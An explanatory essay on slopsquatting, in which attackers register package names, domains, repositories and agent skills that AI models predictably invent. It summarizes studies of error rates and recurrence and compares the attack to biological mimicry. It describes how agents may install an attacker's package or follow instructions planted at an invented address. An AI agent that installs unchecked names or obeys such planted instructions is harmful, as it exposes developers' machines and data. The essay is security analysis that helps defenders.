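# Attackers who exploit predictable AI errors, seen through mimicry, brood parasitism and arms races

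## How AI tools come to recommend things that do not exist

Slopsquatting means registering a software package name because AI models invent it. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download and build on. Many programmers now ask an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which package to use. The model usually names a real package, but sometimes it invents a plausible name that no package has. AI models often repeat the same invented names, so an outsider can collect them, register one, and reach the people and programs that follow the model's recommendation. Web addresses, code repositories and add-ons for AI agents have the same weakness.

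Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five recent AI models nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package mentions in their answers.

### Writing an install command, piece by piece

Python programmers install a package by typing "pip install" and then its name. Suppose somebody asks an AI model for a program that reads Excel spreadsheets. When the model writes "pip install" in its answer, it has to produce a package name next.

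*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes what happens at that point. The AI model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to compute a score for every token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. In the spreadsheet example, "open" might come first, then "py", then "xl", forming openpyxl, a real and popular package.

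No step in this loop looks the name up. The scores come from patterns in the training text, and a string of tokens can fit those patterns very well without being the name of anything. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI model takes the name used for a well-known library in Python code and turns it into a package name that does not exist. This mistake is easy to make because the name used in code often differs from the name used to install the package. For example, programmers install beautifulsoup4 but write bs4 in their code.

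There are also many wrong names a model could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a name four tokens long can take 50,000^4 forms, or about 6 × 10^18. Nearly all are gibberish that the model has a negligible chance of producing, but many are plausible. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, counted 205,474 different invented names in the output of 16 AI models that were current in early 2024.

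This is odd because the right answers are all on file. As Liu and colleagues point out, the registry's list of packages is finite, and a name either is on it or is not. No list could settle whether an AI model has misstated the causes of a war. But ordinary text generation does not consult the registry. An assistant with a search tool or a terminal can check a name before using it, but somebody has to build in that extra step or the assistant has to take it.

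Chance enters at the moment when the decoder picks a token. The simplest decoder always takes the most probable one. Most chatbots instead draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and the temperature controls how much the draw favours the leaders. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. At temperature 0.5 they are 88, 12 and 0.2 percent, and at temperature 2 they are 55, 33 and 12 percent. So a low temperature makes answers repetitive, while a high one lets unlikely tokens through more often. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens before drawing, whatever the temperature.

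Temperature never changes the order of the three tokens, though. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes the general point that temperature changes how the decoder explores the distribution, not the AI model's knowledge. If the token with the highest score leads to an invented name, a low temperature will produce that name nearly every time. If the correct token has the highest score and the wrong one scores far lower, a low temperature will mostly suppress the error and a high one will make it more likely.

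Hydari and Iqbal note that the way a provider groups requests on its servers can also shift the probabilities slightly, so the same question may get different answers even when the decoder adds no randomness. Users cannot always set the temperature, either. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request asks for any temperature but the default. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quoted a similar error from a small GPT-5 model of 2025. For models like these, only the provider can make the draw more or less random.

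Once an invented name is in the text, every later token depends on it, and the rest of the answer tends to support it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese AI model, that they were in a hurry and needed to use a certain package, which did not exist. The answer contained an install command, a usage example, a list of options and even a security tip, and such tidy documentation gives a developer little cause for suspicion. Of the 17 AI models in the study, 16 failed on the same request. The model with the lowest error rate attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft, which removes a reader's main reason to check. The user had supplied the false name in both cases, so the examples show how an AI model builds on a mistake, not how often it starts one.

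Invented package names reach users in more than one way. Spracklen and colleagues looked for them in three places: the install commands in an AI model's answer, the packages it lists when asked what its code needs to run, and the packages it suggests for the original question. They considered the install commands the most dangerous because the user only has to run them.

An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out, removes even that step. Hydari and Iqbal describe a cycle in which the AI model writes text, the surrounding software reads the text as an action, the action produces a result, and the result goes into the text for the next round. A wrong token, which in a chat is only a wrong word on a screen, can therefore be a command that the agent has already run.

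### Registries and free names

What happens next depends on the registry, the public catalogue from which the install command fetches the package. By Churilov's figures, Python's main registry, PyPI, held about 857,000 names in July 2026, and JavaScript's, npm, held about 4.2 million.

Both registries are open by design. Anyone with an email address can publish a package for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Programmers like them largely because they can share useful code within minutes. This openness also means that an unclaimed package name generally goes to the first person who asks for it.

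Registry rules block a good share of invented names, but not all of them. PyPI bars certain names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and outsiders cannot register anything under it. In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team a list of more than a hundred invented names, and the team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration. Socket, a security company, reviewed 18 invented names on npm and ruled out six.

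As long as nobody has registered an invented name, the damage is small. The install command fails, the developer sees an error message, and an automated build may break. Once someone registers the name, the same command succeeds and fetches whatever they have published. If that is malicious code, it runs on the developer's machine. Liu and colleagues warn that when an agent installs the package, the code runs inside the agent's working environment, where it may copy out data, open network connections or get into downstream software. The attacker never needs to contact the victim or tamper with the AI model.

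Registration also defeats the most obvious precaution. A developer who asks only whether the package exists will find that it does.

### From typing errors to invented names

Attackers were exploiting wrong names long before AI models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that people type by mistake, usually a letter or two away from the real one. The practice began with web addresses and spread to software packages. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) cites Nikolai Tschacher's 2016 master's thesis at the University of Hamburg on typosquatting in package managers. Since that thesis, researchers have catalogued thousands of such attacks on PyPI and npm.

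The security researcher Alex Birsan brought dependency confusion to light in 2021. Many companies keep their own packages on a private registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, the company's software may fetch the public copy instead of the internal one. The name is correct, but the software looks for it in the wrong place.

In slopsquatting, the AI model makes the mistake. The developer copies the package name exactly as the model gave it, so careful typing is no protection. Security researcher Bar Lanyado described the risk in 2023, two years before it had a name. The word dates from April 2025 and combines "slop", a slang term for poor AI output, with "typosquatting". *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* credits Seth Larson, the developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, with coining it, and Andrew Nesbitt with making it popular through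 a post on the social network Mastodon. A blog post by Socket spread the term further that month, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* brought Socket's account to a wider readership.

Typosquatting and slopsquatting overlap. Churilov found 104 names that all five AI models in the test invented, and 54 of them differ by a single character from a registered package. An attacker who registered one of those 54 could exploit both human typing errors and AI errors. The other 50 are harder to explain as typing errors. Slopsquatting differs mainly in the source of its traffic, because a popular AI model can give the same wrong name to many unconnected people, while a typing error is one person's accident.

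AI tools can give wrong web addresses as well as wrong package names. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, asked AI models in plain language where to log in to various brands' websites. The answers contained 97 different domains (the part of a web address that somebody has to register). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or without content. An attacker who takes over one of those 28 can put up a fake login page and collect passwords.

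A year later, *Phantom Squatting*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, extended the idea to a much larger scale. Unit 42 put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive AI models and found about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered. It designed the prompts to bring out errors, so the total shows how many such names there are to find but is little evidence of how often an ordinary user meets one. Unlike a package, each domain costs an attacker a small fee.

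Most recently, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that AI models also invent addresses for code repositories (online folders that hold a project's source code) and skills (packaged instructions that give an agent a new ability). They also showed that an agent that fetches a repository or skill from an invented address may follow instructions an attacker has left there.

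A related problem looks much the same to the victim. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that 120 web domains referred to unclaimed names in their llms.txt files, which website owners write for AI tools to read. An agent that relies on such a file can end up installing a stranger's code. Changing how AI models choose their words would not fix this, because the models only repeat bad names that the documentation supplied.

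### Hosts, parasites and two questions

Living things were exploiting one another's mistakes long before AI tools existed, and biologists have terms for describing this. A parasite is an organism that lives off another, its host, at the host's expense. Selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when the individuals that carry them leave more offspring. It requires no planning. If flies that look a little like wasps get eaten less often, later generations of flies will look more like wasps. In slopsquatting, the attacker is the parasite, and the developer or company that installs the package is the host, since it is the one harmed. The AI model fits neither role neatly, because it makes the mistake but someone else is harmed. Biologists who study mimicry call the organism that a mimic resembles, such as the wasp, the "model". Here, "imitated original" means that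 organism, and "AI model" always means the language model.

Does this comparison explain which names attackers choose and how they respond when defenders change something? Would it help to make AI models' answers less predictable? Suppose an AI model gives an invented name in 100 out of 10,000 answers. By registering one invented name, an attacker can exploit all 100 answers if they contain the same name, but only one if they each contain a different name. The model is wrong just as often in both cases, though, and an attacker who pays nothing for a name can register more than one.

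## What makes an AI model's error predictable

To exploit an invented name, an attacker has to register it before the victims' AI models produce it. Frequent errors are of little use to the attacker if nobody can predict which names a model will invent. The attack therefore depends both on the error rate and on whether the same invented name recurs when someone repeats the prompt, rewords it, or uses a newer model. Researchers have measured the error rate well and the effect of repeating a prompt fairly well, but most of the evidence on rewording and newer models is indirect.

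### Same error rate, different exposure

Suppose AI models A and B each answer 10,000 questions about packages, and 400 of each model's answers contain one invented name. Both models have an error rate of 4 percent. Model A gives the same invented name in 200 answers, two other names in 50 answers each, and a different name in each of the remaining 100. Model B gives 200 different invented names, each in two answers.

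An attacker's exposure, the number of requests that end at a name the attacker holds, is

E = N × r × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)

where N is the number of requests, r is the error rate per answer, k is the number of names the attacker holds, and p_i is the share of all errors that fall on the i-th of them. For model A and its commonest name this gives 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 200.

| Names the attacker registers | Exposure, model A | Exposure, model B |
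|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 6 |
| 100 | 397 | 200 |

The columns differ in how concentrated the errors are, which the error rate does not show. An attacker with one name reaches 100 times as many people through model A as through model B, but an attacker with 100 names reaches only twice as many. Concentration therefore matters most where names are expensive or the attacker can hold only a few.

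Real AI models differ about as much as these imaginary ones. Spira and colleagues asked six models, 100 times each, for the command that downloads a given code repository. For one project, neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 2.5 Flash ever gave the right address. But GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong address 98 percent of the time, while Gemini's most common wrong address made up 9 percent of its answers. Across all the recent projects in the test, a model gave between 1 and 91 different addresses for a single project.

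An AI model's errors can also be repeatable without being concentrated. The model could invent a different name for each question but give the same name every time that question is asked. An attacker would then need a separate name for each question people ask.

### How often AI models invent package names

The best-known error rates describe AI models that are now old. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) put programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, which yielded the 205,474 invented package names. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages mentioned by commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, did not exist. The average was 21.7 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

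Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions. Half came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and an AI model had written the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Five newer models answered each question once, giving 199,840 answers. Counted per mention, the error rate ran from 3.63 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, had a rate of 4.80 percent, so the large gap between commercial and open models has closed among leading models. Smaller open models, which many people still run on their own machines, may do worse.

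The similarity between 3.63 and 3.59 is only rough and doesn't establish that the best models have not improved in two years, because the two studies collected package names differently. Besides install commands, Spracklen and colleagues used the models' own lists of packages, while Churilov used the import statements in the code.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per mention or per answer. Churilov's rates per answer range from 2.15 to 3.39 percent, and they rank the models differently from the rates per mention. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

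A third way of counting gives much higher figures. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations of agent skills in 12 set-ups, some plain AI models and some agents. Depending on the set-up, between 6.5 and 62.0 percent of the different names recommended belonged to no skill the researchers could find. They counted each name once, so a real skill that a model recommends a thousand times counts the same as an invented one that it recommends once. This tends to push the rate up, so the gap between the 62 percent and Churilov's 5 percent does not show that skills are twelve times as risky.

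Churilov's own figures have changed too. The first three versions of the paper gave a range of 4.62 to 6.10 percent per mention, which Churilov withdrew in version 4, from November 2026. Other people have quoted the range widely, and it also appears in a listing for an October 2026 conference talk from OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security.

Two mistakes had inflated the earlier rates. Churilov had checked names against package lists from 2025, so packages published after those lists were made, but before the test, looked invented. More seriously, the earlier versions counted many correct imports as invented names because some packages, such as beautifulsoup4, go by a different name in Python code.

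Version 4 checks every name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's creation date with when the model wrote the name. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were strings no registry would accept as a name. The rest were unclear cases and one spelling variant.

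The study's count of invented packages still has some error in both directions. The list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches still count as invented. The study also looked for only two forms of install command, so it missed packages that appeared only in other forms.

The rate also depends on what people ask. Across all five models, questions written by an AI model led to invented names in 4.8 to 5.4 percent of mentions, while questions from Stack Overflow did so in 2.3 to 3.1 percent. Neither set is a sample of what programmers now type into their assistants, so the rate in daily use could lie outside the published range.

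### Asking the same question again

Seeing an AI model invent a name once is not enough to tell whether it will do so again. Spracklen and colleagues tested this on four of the models they studied. They reran 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name, ten times each, and counted how often the original name returned. It returned every time in 43 percent of cases, never in 39 percent, and some of the time in the remaining 18 percent.

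Random draws would produce such a split if some wrong names have by far the highest scores and other wrong names came from an unlikely draw. When a wrong name leads by that much, drawing again is unlikely to give the right one.

The researchers chose the 500 prompts from those that had produced an invented name in the first round. A prompt that leads to an invented name every time is ten times as likely to pass that test as one that does so in a tenth of its runs. The 43 percent figure therefore fairly describes the errors that users run into, but it overstates how many prompts have a fixed wrong answer. It also covers only Python and models that few programmers still use.

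Churilov's replication cannot update these figures, because each model answered each question only once. The closest recent work is by Yuan and colleagues, who ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven set-ups in 2026. For each prompt and set-up, they counted how often the most common invented skill name appeared in the ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that name appeared 7.8 times on average, and all ten times in 53 percent of cases. With the open models, it appeared 1.5 to 2.0 times. These scores are close to the minimum of 1, since a name has to appear at least once to be counted.

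The two tests differ too much to treat the 53 percent as a rise from 43 percent. One is about packages and the other about skills. More importantly, Spracklen and colleagues fixed the name before the ten runs began, whereas Yuan and colleagues chose the most common name after seeing the runs, which favours repetition. The newer test does show that a widely used model of 2026 can still repeat an invented name very reliably, and that models differ greatly in how consistently they do this.

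Yuan and colleagues also worked out how many names an attacker would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 25 most common names covered 63 percent of the invented recommendations in the experiment, and 50 names covered 96 percent. For all seven set-ups combined, 500 names covered 57 percent. However, every prompt occurs ten times in the data, so a name tied to a single prompt can count ten times. Fifty names will probably cover a much smaller share when thousands of people ask different questions.

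### Changing the words or the question

Two people rarely type exactly the same prompt, so the names useful to an attacker are those that come up in answers to many differently worded questions.

Churilov's data give some evidence of this, although the study did not set out to test it. Each of the five models saw each question only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at least one invented name in about 935 of its answers, but those answers contained only 605 different invented names, so some names must have come up in answers to different questions. Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names and mentioned them 6,363 times. The 104 names that all five models invented made up 2,699 of those mentions, so under 5 percent of the names accounted for 42 percent of the errors.

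Yuan and colleagues report far less recurrence. In their main experiment, 15,000 different prompts led to 6,212 invented recommendations with 5,669 different names, which would mean that almost every name occurred only once. However, their counts of invented names for the 12 set-ups add up to more than 18,000. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 5,669 names if 93 percent of them came from only one set-up each, as they also report. Until somebody explains the difference, Churilov's counts are the better evidence on recurrence.

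Spira and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking for a repository in nine ways, including plain orders, questions and requests to print the necessary command. They used Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that works in a text terminal and can search the web. The phrasing made a great difference, mostly because it affected whether the assistant searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99 percent of runs when told simply to download a project, and got the address wrong in 12 percent. When asked to print the download command, it searched in 2 percent of runs and was wrong in 98 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite tendency, searching in 21 percent of runs after the plain order and in 49 percent when asked to print the command.

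Across all the phrasings, 93.4 percent of addresses were right when the assistant searched, and 99.1 percent were wrong when it did not. So new wording can prompt a search, but it does not supply a fact that the model lacks. Careful prompting is not a reliable fix, because the wording that made one model search led another to answer without searching.

For one further project, the researchers recorded whether the wrong address stayed the same. When asked directly for the download command, five of six AI models gave one particular wrong address more often than any other answer. When given a plain order through Cursor CLI instead, four of seven models gave that same address most often. The error persisted when the wording and software changed, but this is a single case, and the researchers had picked the project to demonstrate the attack.

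### New AI models and new projects

The invented names an attacker collects from one AI model may become useless when the provider replaces that model. Churilov used the same questions as Spracklen and colleagues but did not check whether the 2026 models invent the same names as the 2024 models. The limited evidence available comes from comparing closely related models.

Most invented names seem to be specific to one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and appeared within months of each other, but they shared only 17.6 percent of the names that either one invented. In the 2024 study, 81 percent of the invented names were unique to the model that invented them, although several of the 16 models were versions of one another. A new release will therefore probably drop many of its predecessor's wrong names and introduce others. Names that models from different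 companies share are more likely to last, because no single company's training explains them.

As new projects appear, AI models make new errors about them. A model given only a project's name has to supply the owner's name to complete the repository's address. Spira and colleagues compared ten repositories from 2025 that were popular at the time of the study with five from 2013 to 2018. Without web search, the six models they tested gave a wrong owner in 92.4 percent of answers about the recent projects and 0.9 percent of answers about the old ones. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for repositories, "up to 85%".) In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

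Attackers could exploit only some of the wrong addresses. About 27 percent of the answers on recent projects named an owner that did not exist and that somebody could have registered. Many other wrong addresses pointed to an existing account unrelated to the project, and some contained only a placeholder where the owner's name should be.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. In their test, models gave the right owner only for projects older than the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. If that is right, each new model will learn the addresses of last year's projects but make mistakes about this year's, so new wrong addresses will keep replacing old ones.

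Age is probably not the whole explanation. The five old repositories are among the most popular on GitHub, the website that hosts them. Each has more than 180,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity, while the recent ones have between 8,000 and 51,000. People have therefore written much more about the old projects, regardless of age. Churilov's results also suggest that the amount of text matters. Half the questions in the shared set concerned topics popular in 2023, which was recent when Spracklen and colleagues wrote them. By 2026 these topics were no longer new to any model, but the Stack Overflow questions about them still led to invented names in 3.10 percent of mentions, compared with 2.28 percent for the older questions.

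A model can get a name wrong even when the user has just supplied it. Spira and colleagues asked an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to install 14 agent skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it used a name that nobody had registered, and for most of the skills it did so every time. The researchers chose these skills because their names seemed easy to get wrong, so this is not an error rate for skills in general.

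In some of these failures, the skill's display title was very different from its registered name, and the assistant built a name from the title. In others, it dropped a word from the name the user had typed. Spira and colleagues think it did so because the marketplace's installation instructions, which the assistant reads at every request, keep repeating that word. The age of the skills does not explain the failures. Replacing the AI model helped very little. Across four models, 38 of 40 attempts to install one popular skill led to the same unregistered name.

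### Why the same wrong names come back

Spracklen and colleagues describe the precise causes as an open question, but the invented names have enough in common to suggest where many of them come from.

One source of predictable errors is a naming convention that an AI model applies too widely. Ember, a toolkit for building websites in JavaScript, uses names such as @ember/service for parts of its code. Many JavaScript packages have names of this form, so a model may tell the user to install @ember/service. But Ember delivers that part only inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under that name.

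OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software, is a similar case. It has about 170 packages under its own prefix, and many of their names follow a regular scheme. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that uses three of them. Two exist, @opentelemetry/sdk-metrics and @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http. The third, @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger, does not, although it looks as if it ought to. (Outsiders cannot register names under either prefix.)

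Informal names in the training text are another likely source of these errors. In tutorials and forum posts, people often call a package by the name of its module, command or maker. Human readers who know what is meant aren't misled, but an AI model trained on text that uses the informal name many times may put it in an install command.

Willison (2024) describes a well-known example that Bar Lanyado found when he asked several AI models 2,500 programming questions. The models repeatedly told users to install huggingface-cli, a package name that Lanyado has since registered. A command of that name did exist, but it came as an optional part of a package with a different name. The models had combined two things that do belong together but still got the package name wrong.

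Models also carry over real names from other programming languages and catalogues. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the invented Python names were real packages in JavaScript. Similarly, 15 percent of the invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues collected were real packages on PyPI or npm.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found related patterns in Rust, a language for fast and secure system software. Rust packages are called crates. Of the invented names that came up more than ten times, 38.9 percent clearly came from another language or platform. In about a third of the cases they compared with real crates, the invented name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had.

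Their largest group of errors, 45 percent, consisted of parts of Rust's standard library that the AI models seemed to treat as separate packages. Different models also shared these errors most often. But the group may be too large, because the researchers counted the word before a double colon as a reference to a package, and Rust programmers correctly write a library module's short name there after importing it. That would be much the same miscounting that Churilov had to correct in Python.

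*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that models from different families leave off the same part of a version number and so specify releases that never existed. The paper attributes this to something in the training text that the families share.

In all these explanations, the errors are stable because the wrong name gets a high score whenever the subject comes up. This happens when thousands of web pages use an informal name, or when hundreds of packages follow a naming convention. Random sampling and the exact wording of the prompt then make little difference. Other companies train their AI models on much of the same public text, so some of the same errors appear in their models too.

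Outdated training data explains few of the Python package names that AI models invent. Spracklen and colleagues had expected many invented names to belong to packages that had since disappeared from the registry, but only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names, or 0.17 percent, did. The other explanations have not been tested as directly. They rest mainly on what the invented names look like, and none of these studies removed the misleading text from a model's training data to see whether the error went away.

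Knowing the causes is not enough to work out most of the names in advance. In the 2024 study, only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed by six characters or more. In Rust the names are closer to real ones, and about 41 percent of the errors that did not involve library modules were within two characters. To learn which wrong names a model gives, one generally has to ask it many questions and check the answers against the registry. This is not expensive, as Churilov estimates that querying all five models in the 2026 study cost about $1,160, and paid for the study out of personal funds apart from a free credit from Google.

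## Mimicry and the exploitation of existing expectations

Some invented names are one letter away from a real package's name, while others resemble no real package. Attackers can exploit both kinds, but only the first looks like mimicry as biologists usually understand it.

In mimicry, a mimic resembles an original, and a receiver mistakes the mimic for the original. The entomologist Richard Vane-Wright defined it in these terms in 1980 and added that the mimic must gain from the mistake. Biologists still argue over the details. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) suggest that a trait counts as mimicry if its function is to put the receiver in the same state as the original would, and it does so by being a partial copy of the original.

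A trait has a function, roughly, when it exists because of what it does. Natural selection gives a harmless fly's stripes their function, and a liar's intentions give a lie its function. A pebble that happens to look like a beetle is not a mimic, because its resemblance has no function.

### Who gains from the resemblance

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless organism looks like a harmful one. Drone flies have the bands of a honeybee but no sting, and predators that avoid bees tend to leave the flies alone too.

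In Müllerian mimicry, all the lookalikes are harmful and all of them benefit. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad, so a bird that has eaten one soon learns to avoid both.

In aggressive mimicry, the mimic gains a meal or a host. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of female *Photinus* fireflies, then eat the *Photinus* males that come looking for a mate. Cuckoo eggs that look like the host's own are another example.

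In 1976 Vane-Wright proposed classifying mimicry by who gains and who loses. The German biologist Wolfgang Wickler, who wrote a well-known book on mimicry in 1968, cared more about whether anyone is deceived. By that standard Müllerian mimicry hardly counts as mimicry, because a bird that avoids a viceroy butterfly is avoiding something that does taste bad.

Typosquatting is aggressive mimicry under either scheme. The attacker gains by fooling the developer, who is harmed, and the real package may lose some of its users' trust.

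Gabriel Jamie's later scheme, from 2017, classifies mimicry by what the mimic copies. De Solan and Aubier (2019), in *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry*, explain it using the terms "signal" and "cue". A signal is a trait that evolved mainly because of its effect on receivers, such as a warning colour. A cue also informs receivers, but it evolved for other reasons. Some spiders are shaped like ants, which keeps predators away because ants bite and spray acid. The shape is a cue in the ant, because it did not evolve as a warning, but it is a signal in the spider.

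De Solan and Aubier complain that Jamie gave no convincing example of a cue in protective mimicry, and they supply several. They also admit that signals and cues are hard to tell apart in the field, because one trait can serve many purposes.

The distinction between signals and cues is useful for software. The name of a popular package works like a signal, because its makers chose it so that people would recognise it, and a typosquatter imitates it. An install command followed by a usage example works more like a cue. People write such instructions to explain a package, and readers infer that the package exists, but an AI model can produce the same kind of instructions for a package that does not exist.

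### Biases and traps that need no original

In sensory exploitation, a signal succeeds because it fits a preference the receiver already had. The signal does not have to copy anything. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* explains that, to show the preference came first, researchers look for it in related species, including those that lack the signal.

Male túngara frogs can add short notes, which biologists call chucks, to the end of their whining call. *Development of Communication Behaviour* recounts how Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand added chucks to the calls of a related species, creating a kind of call new to that species. The females preferred it, and they are unlikely to have acquired this preference from the calls of their own males.

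None of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov counted belonged to a package when the AI models wrote them, so the models' tendency to give these names also does not depend on an attacker having registered them. In other cases, an attacker may have registered the name first. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. A model could have learned such a name from the package itself or from reports about it.

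An experiment on spiders shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lure works by exploiting a bias or by resembling something else. The jewelled spider of north-eastern Australia has bright yellow or white bands that attract insects to its web. White (2024), in *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers*, placed yellow flowers either 60 or 430 centimetres from the webs of 96 spiders, 24 in each of four groups. The flowers closely matched the yellow spiders but not the white ones. White checked the webs every half hour for new prey or damage.

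| | Flower nearby | Flower far away |
|---|---|---|
| Spider matches the flower | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Spider does not match | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The figures are average prey interceptions per hour, calculated from White's statistical model. Matching the flower helped only when it was close, and the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.042).

White takes the result as support for the idea that deception works best when the real thing is nearby. However, *Crab Spider Lures Prey In Flowerless Neighborhoods* uses the same spider as an example of luring that need not involve resemblance to any original. Both could be partly right, since insects may be drawn to bright colours in general and also be easier to fool when a similar flower is nearby. The 1.8 interceptions per hour with distant flowers do not measure the general attraction, though, because webs also catch insects by accident and White did not test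 a group of spiders with their colours covered.

The boundary between mimicry and this sort of exploitation also depends on how mimicry is defined. Dalziell and Welbergen (2016), in *Mimicry for all modalities*, require the receiver to perceive the similarity between mimic and original. Artiga and Paternotte think this requirement is too strict for a moth, which can respond wrongly to a false scent without comparing it to anything.

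In an evolutionary trap, described by Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman in 2002, an animal follows a cue that used to lead to good results, but its surroundings have changed, often because of people, and following the cue now harms it. Unlike mimicry, this requires no deceiver and no original to imitate.

In a famous example, male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose shiny, dimpled glass looks like the back of a very large female. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported a test in which they put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two had attracted beetles. The males stayed until somebody removed them, and ants attacked one while it was on a bottle. Four bottles are too few to estimate how often this happens.

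The bottle looks like a female beetle but does not mimic one, since nobody gave it that surface to attract beetles. The ants did not make the bottle or cause the beetle's mistake, but they took advantage of a beetle that would not leave. An attacker who registers a name that an AI has invented exploits an error someone else made, much as the ants did.

Developers have long treated specific, well-explained install commands as trustworthy. When people wrote most of these commands, the author had usually run the command or copied it from someone who had. AI models can now write equally convincing commands that nobody has run. If such a command names a package that doesn't exist, following it becomes dangerous once an attacker registers a package under that name.

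### How many invented names resemble a real one?

Churilov's data allow a rough test of how far resemblance to real packages explains the names that AI models invent. All five models in the data invented 104 of the same names, so switching between them would not avoid these names. Churilov sorted the 104 names by their relation to real packages and counted how often the models mentioned them.

| Relation to real packages | Python names | JavaScript names | All names | Mentions |
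|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an organisation's own reserved space | 0 | 4 | 4 | 148 |
| One edit from a registered package | 49 | 5 | 54 | 1,571 |
| Neither | 39 | 7 | 46 | 980 |
| Total | 88 | 16 | 104 | 2,699 |

One edit means adding, removing or replacing a single character, not counting spelling differences that the registry ignores. The 54 near misses make up 58 percent of the mentions, so the names most like typosquats appear a little more often than the rest. The 46 names in the last group make up 36 percent.

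The four names in reserved space are Ember names such as @ember/service. No outsider can register them, so attackers cannot exploit this predictable model error in this way.

Some of the 54 near misses could be accidental, although they look like good evidence for mimicry. PyPI and npm together hold about five million names, so a short name is likely to closely resemble at least one of them. When Churilov allowed two edits instead of one, 81 of the 104 names matched a registered package, so the current version of the study uses the one-edit limit.

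Crowding probably doesn't fully explain the near misses. If it did, they should be more common on npm, which holds about five times as many names as PyPI. They are less common there, making up 5 of the 12 npm names outside reserved space, compared with 49 of the 88 Python names. But twelve names is a very small sample, and the lengths of the names could also explain the difference.

In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, compared with 81 of the 104 names that all five models share. The shared names may therefore be unusually close to real ones, which would make sense if a popular package led different models to make the same mistake. Length could again explain part of the difference, as could PyPI's growth since 2024.

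Biologists face the same problem of accidental lookalikes. *Who Resembles Whom?*, a study of tropical reef fishes, gives several criteria for telling mimicry from coincidence. One is whether the supposed mimic has features that its close relatives lack. Another is whether the animal it deceives can recognise the original and knows its value.

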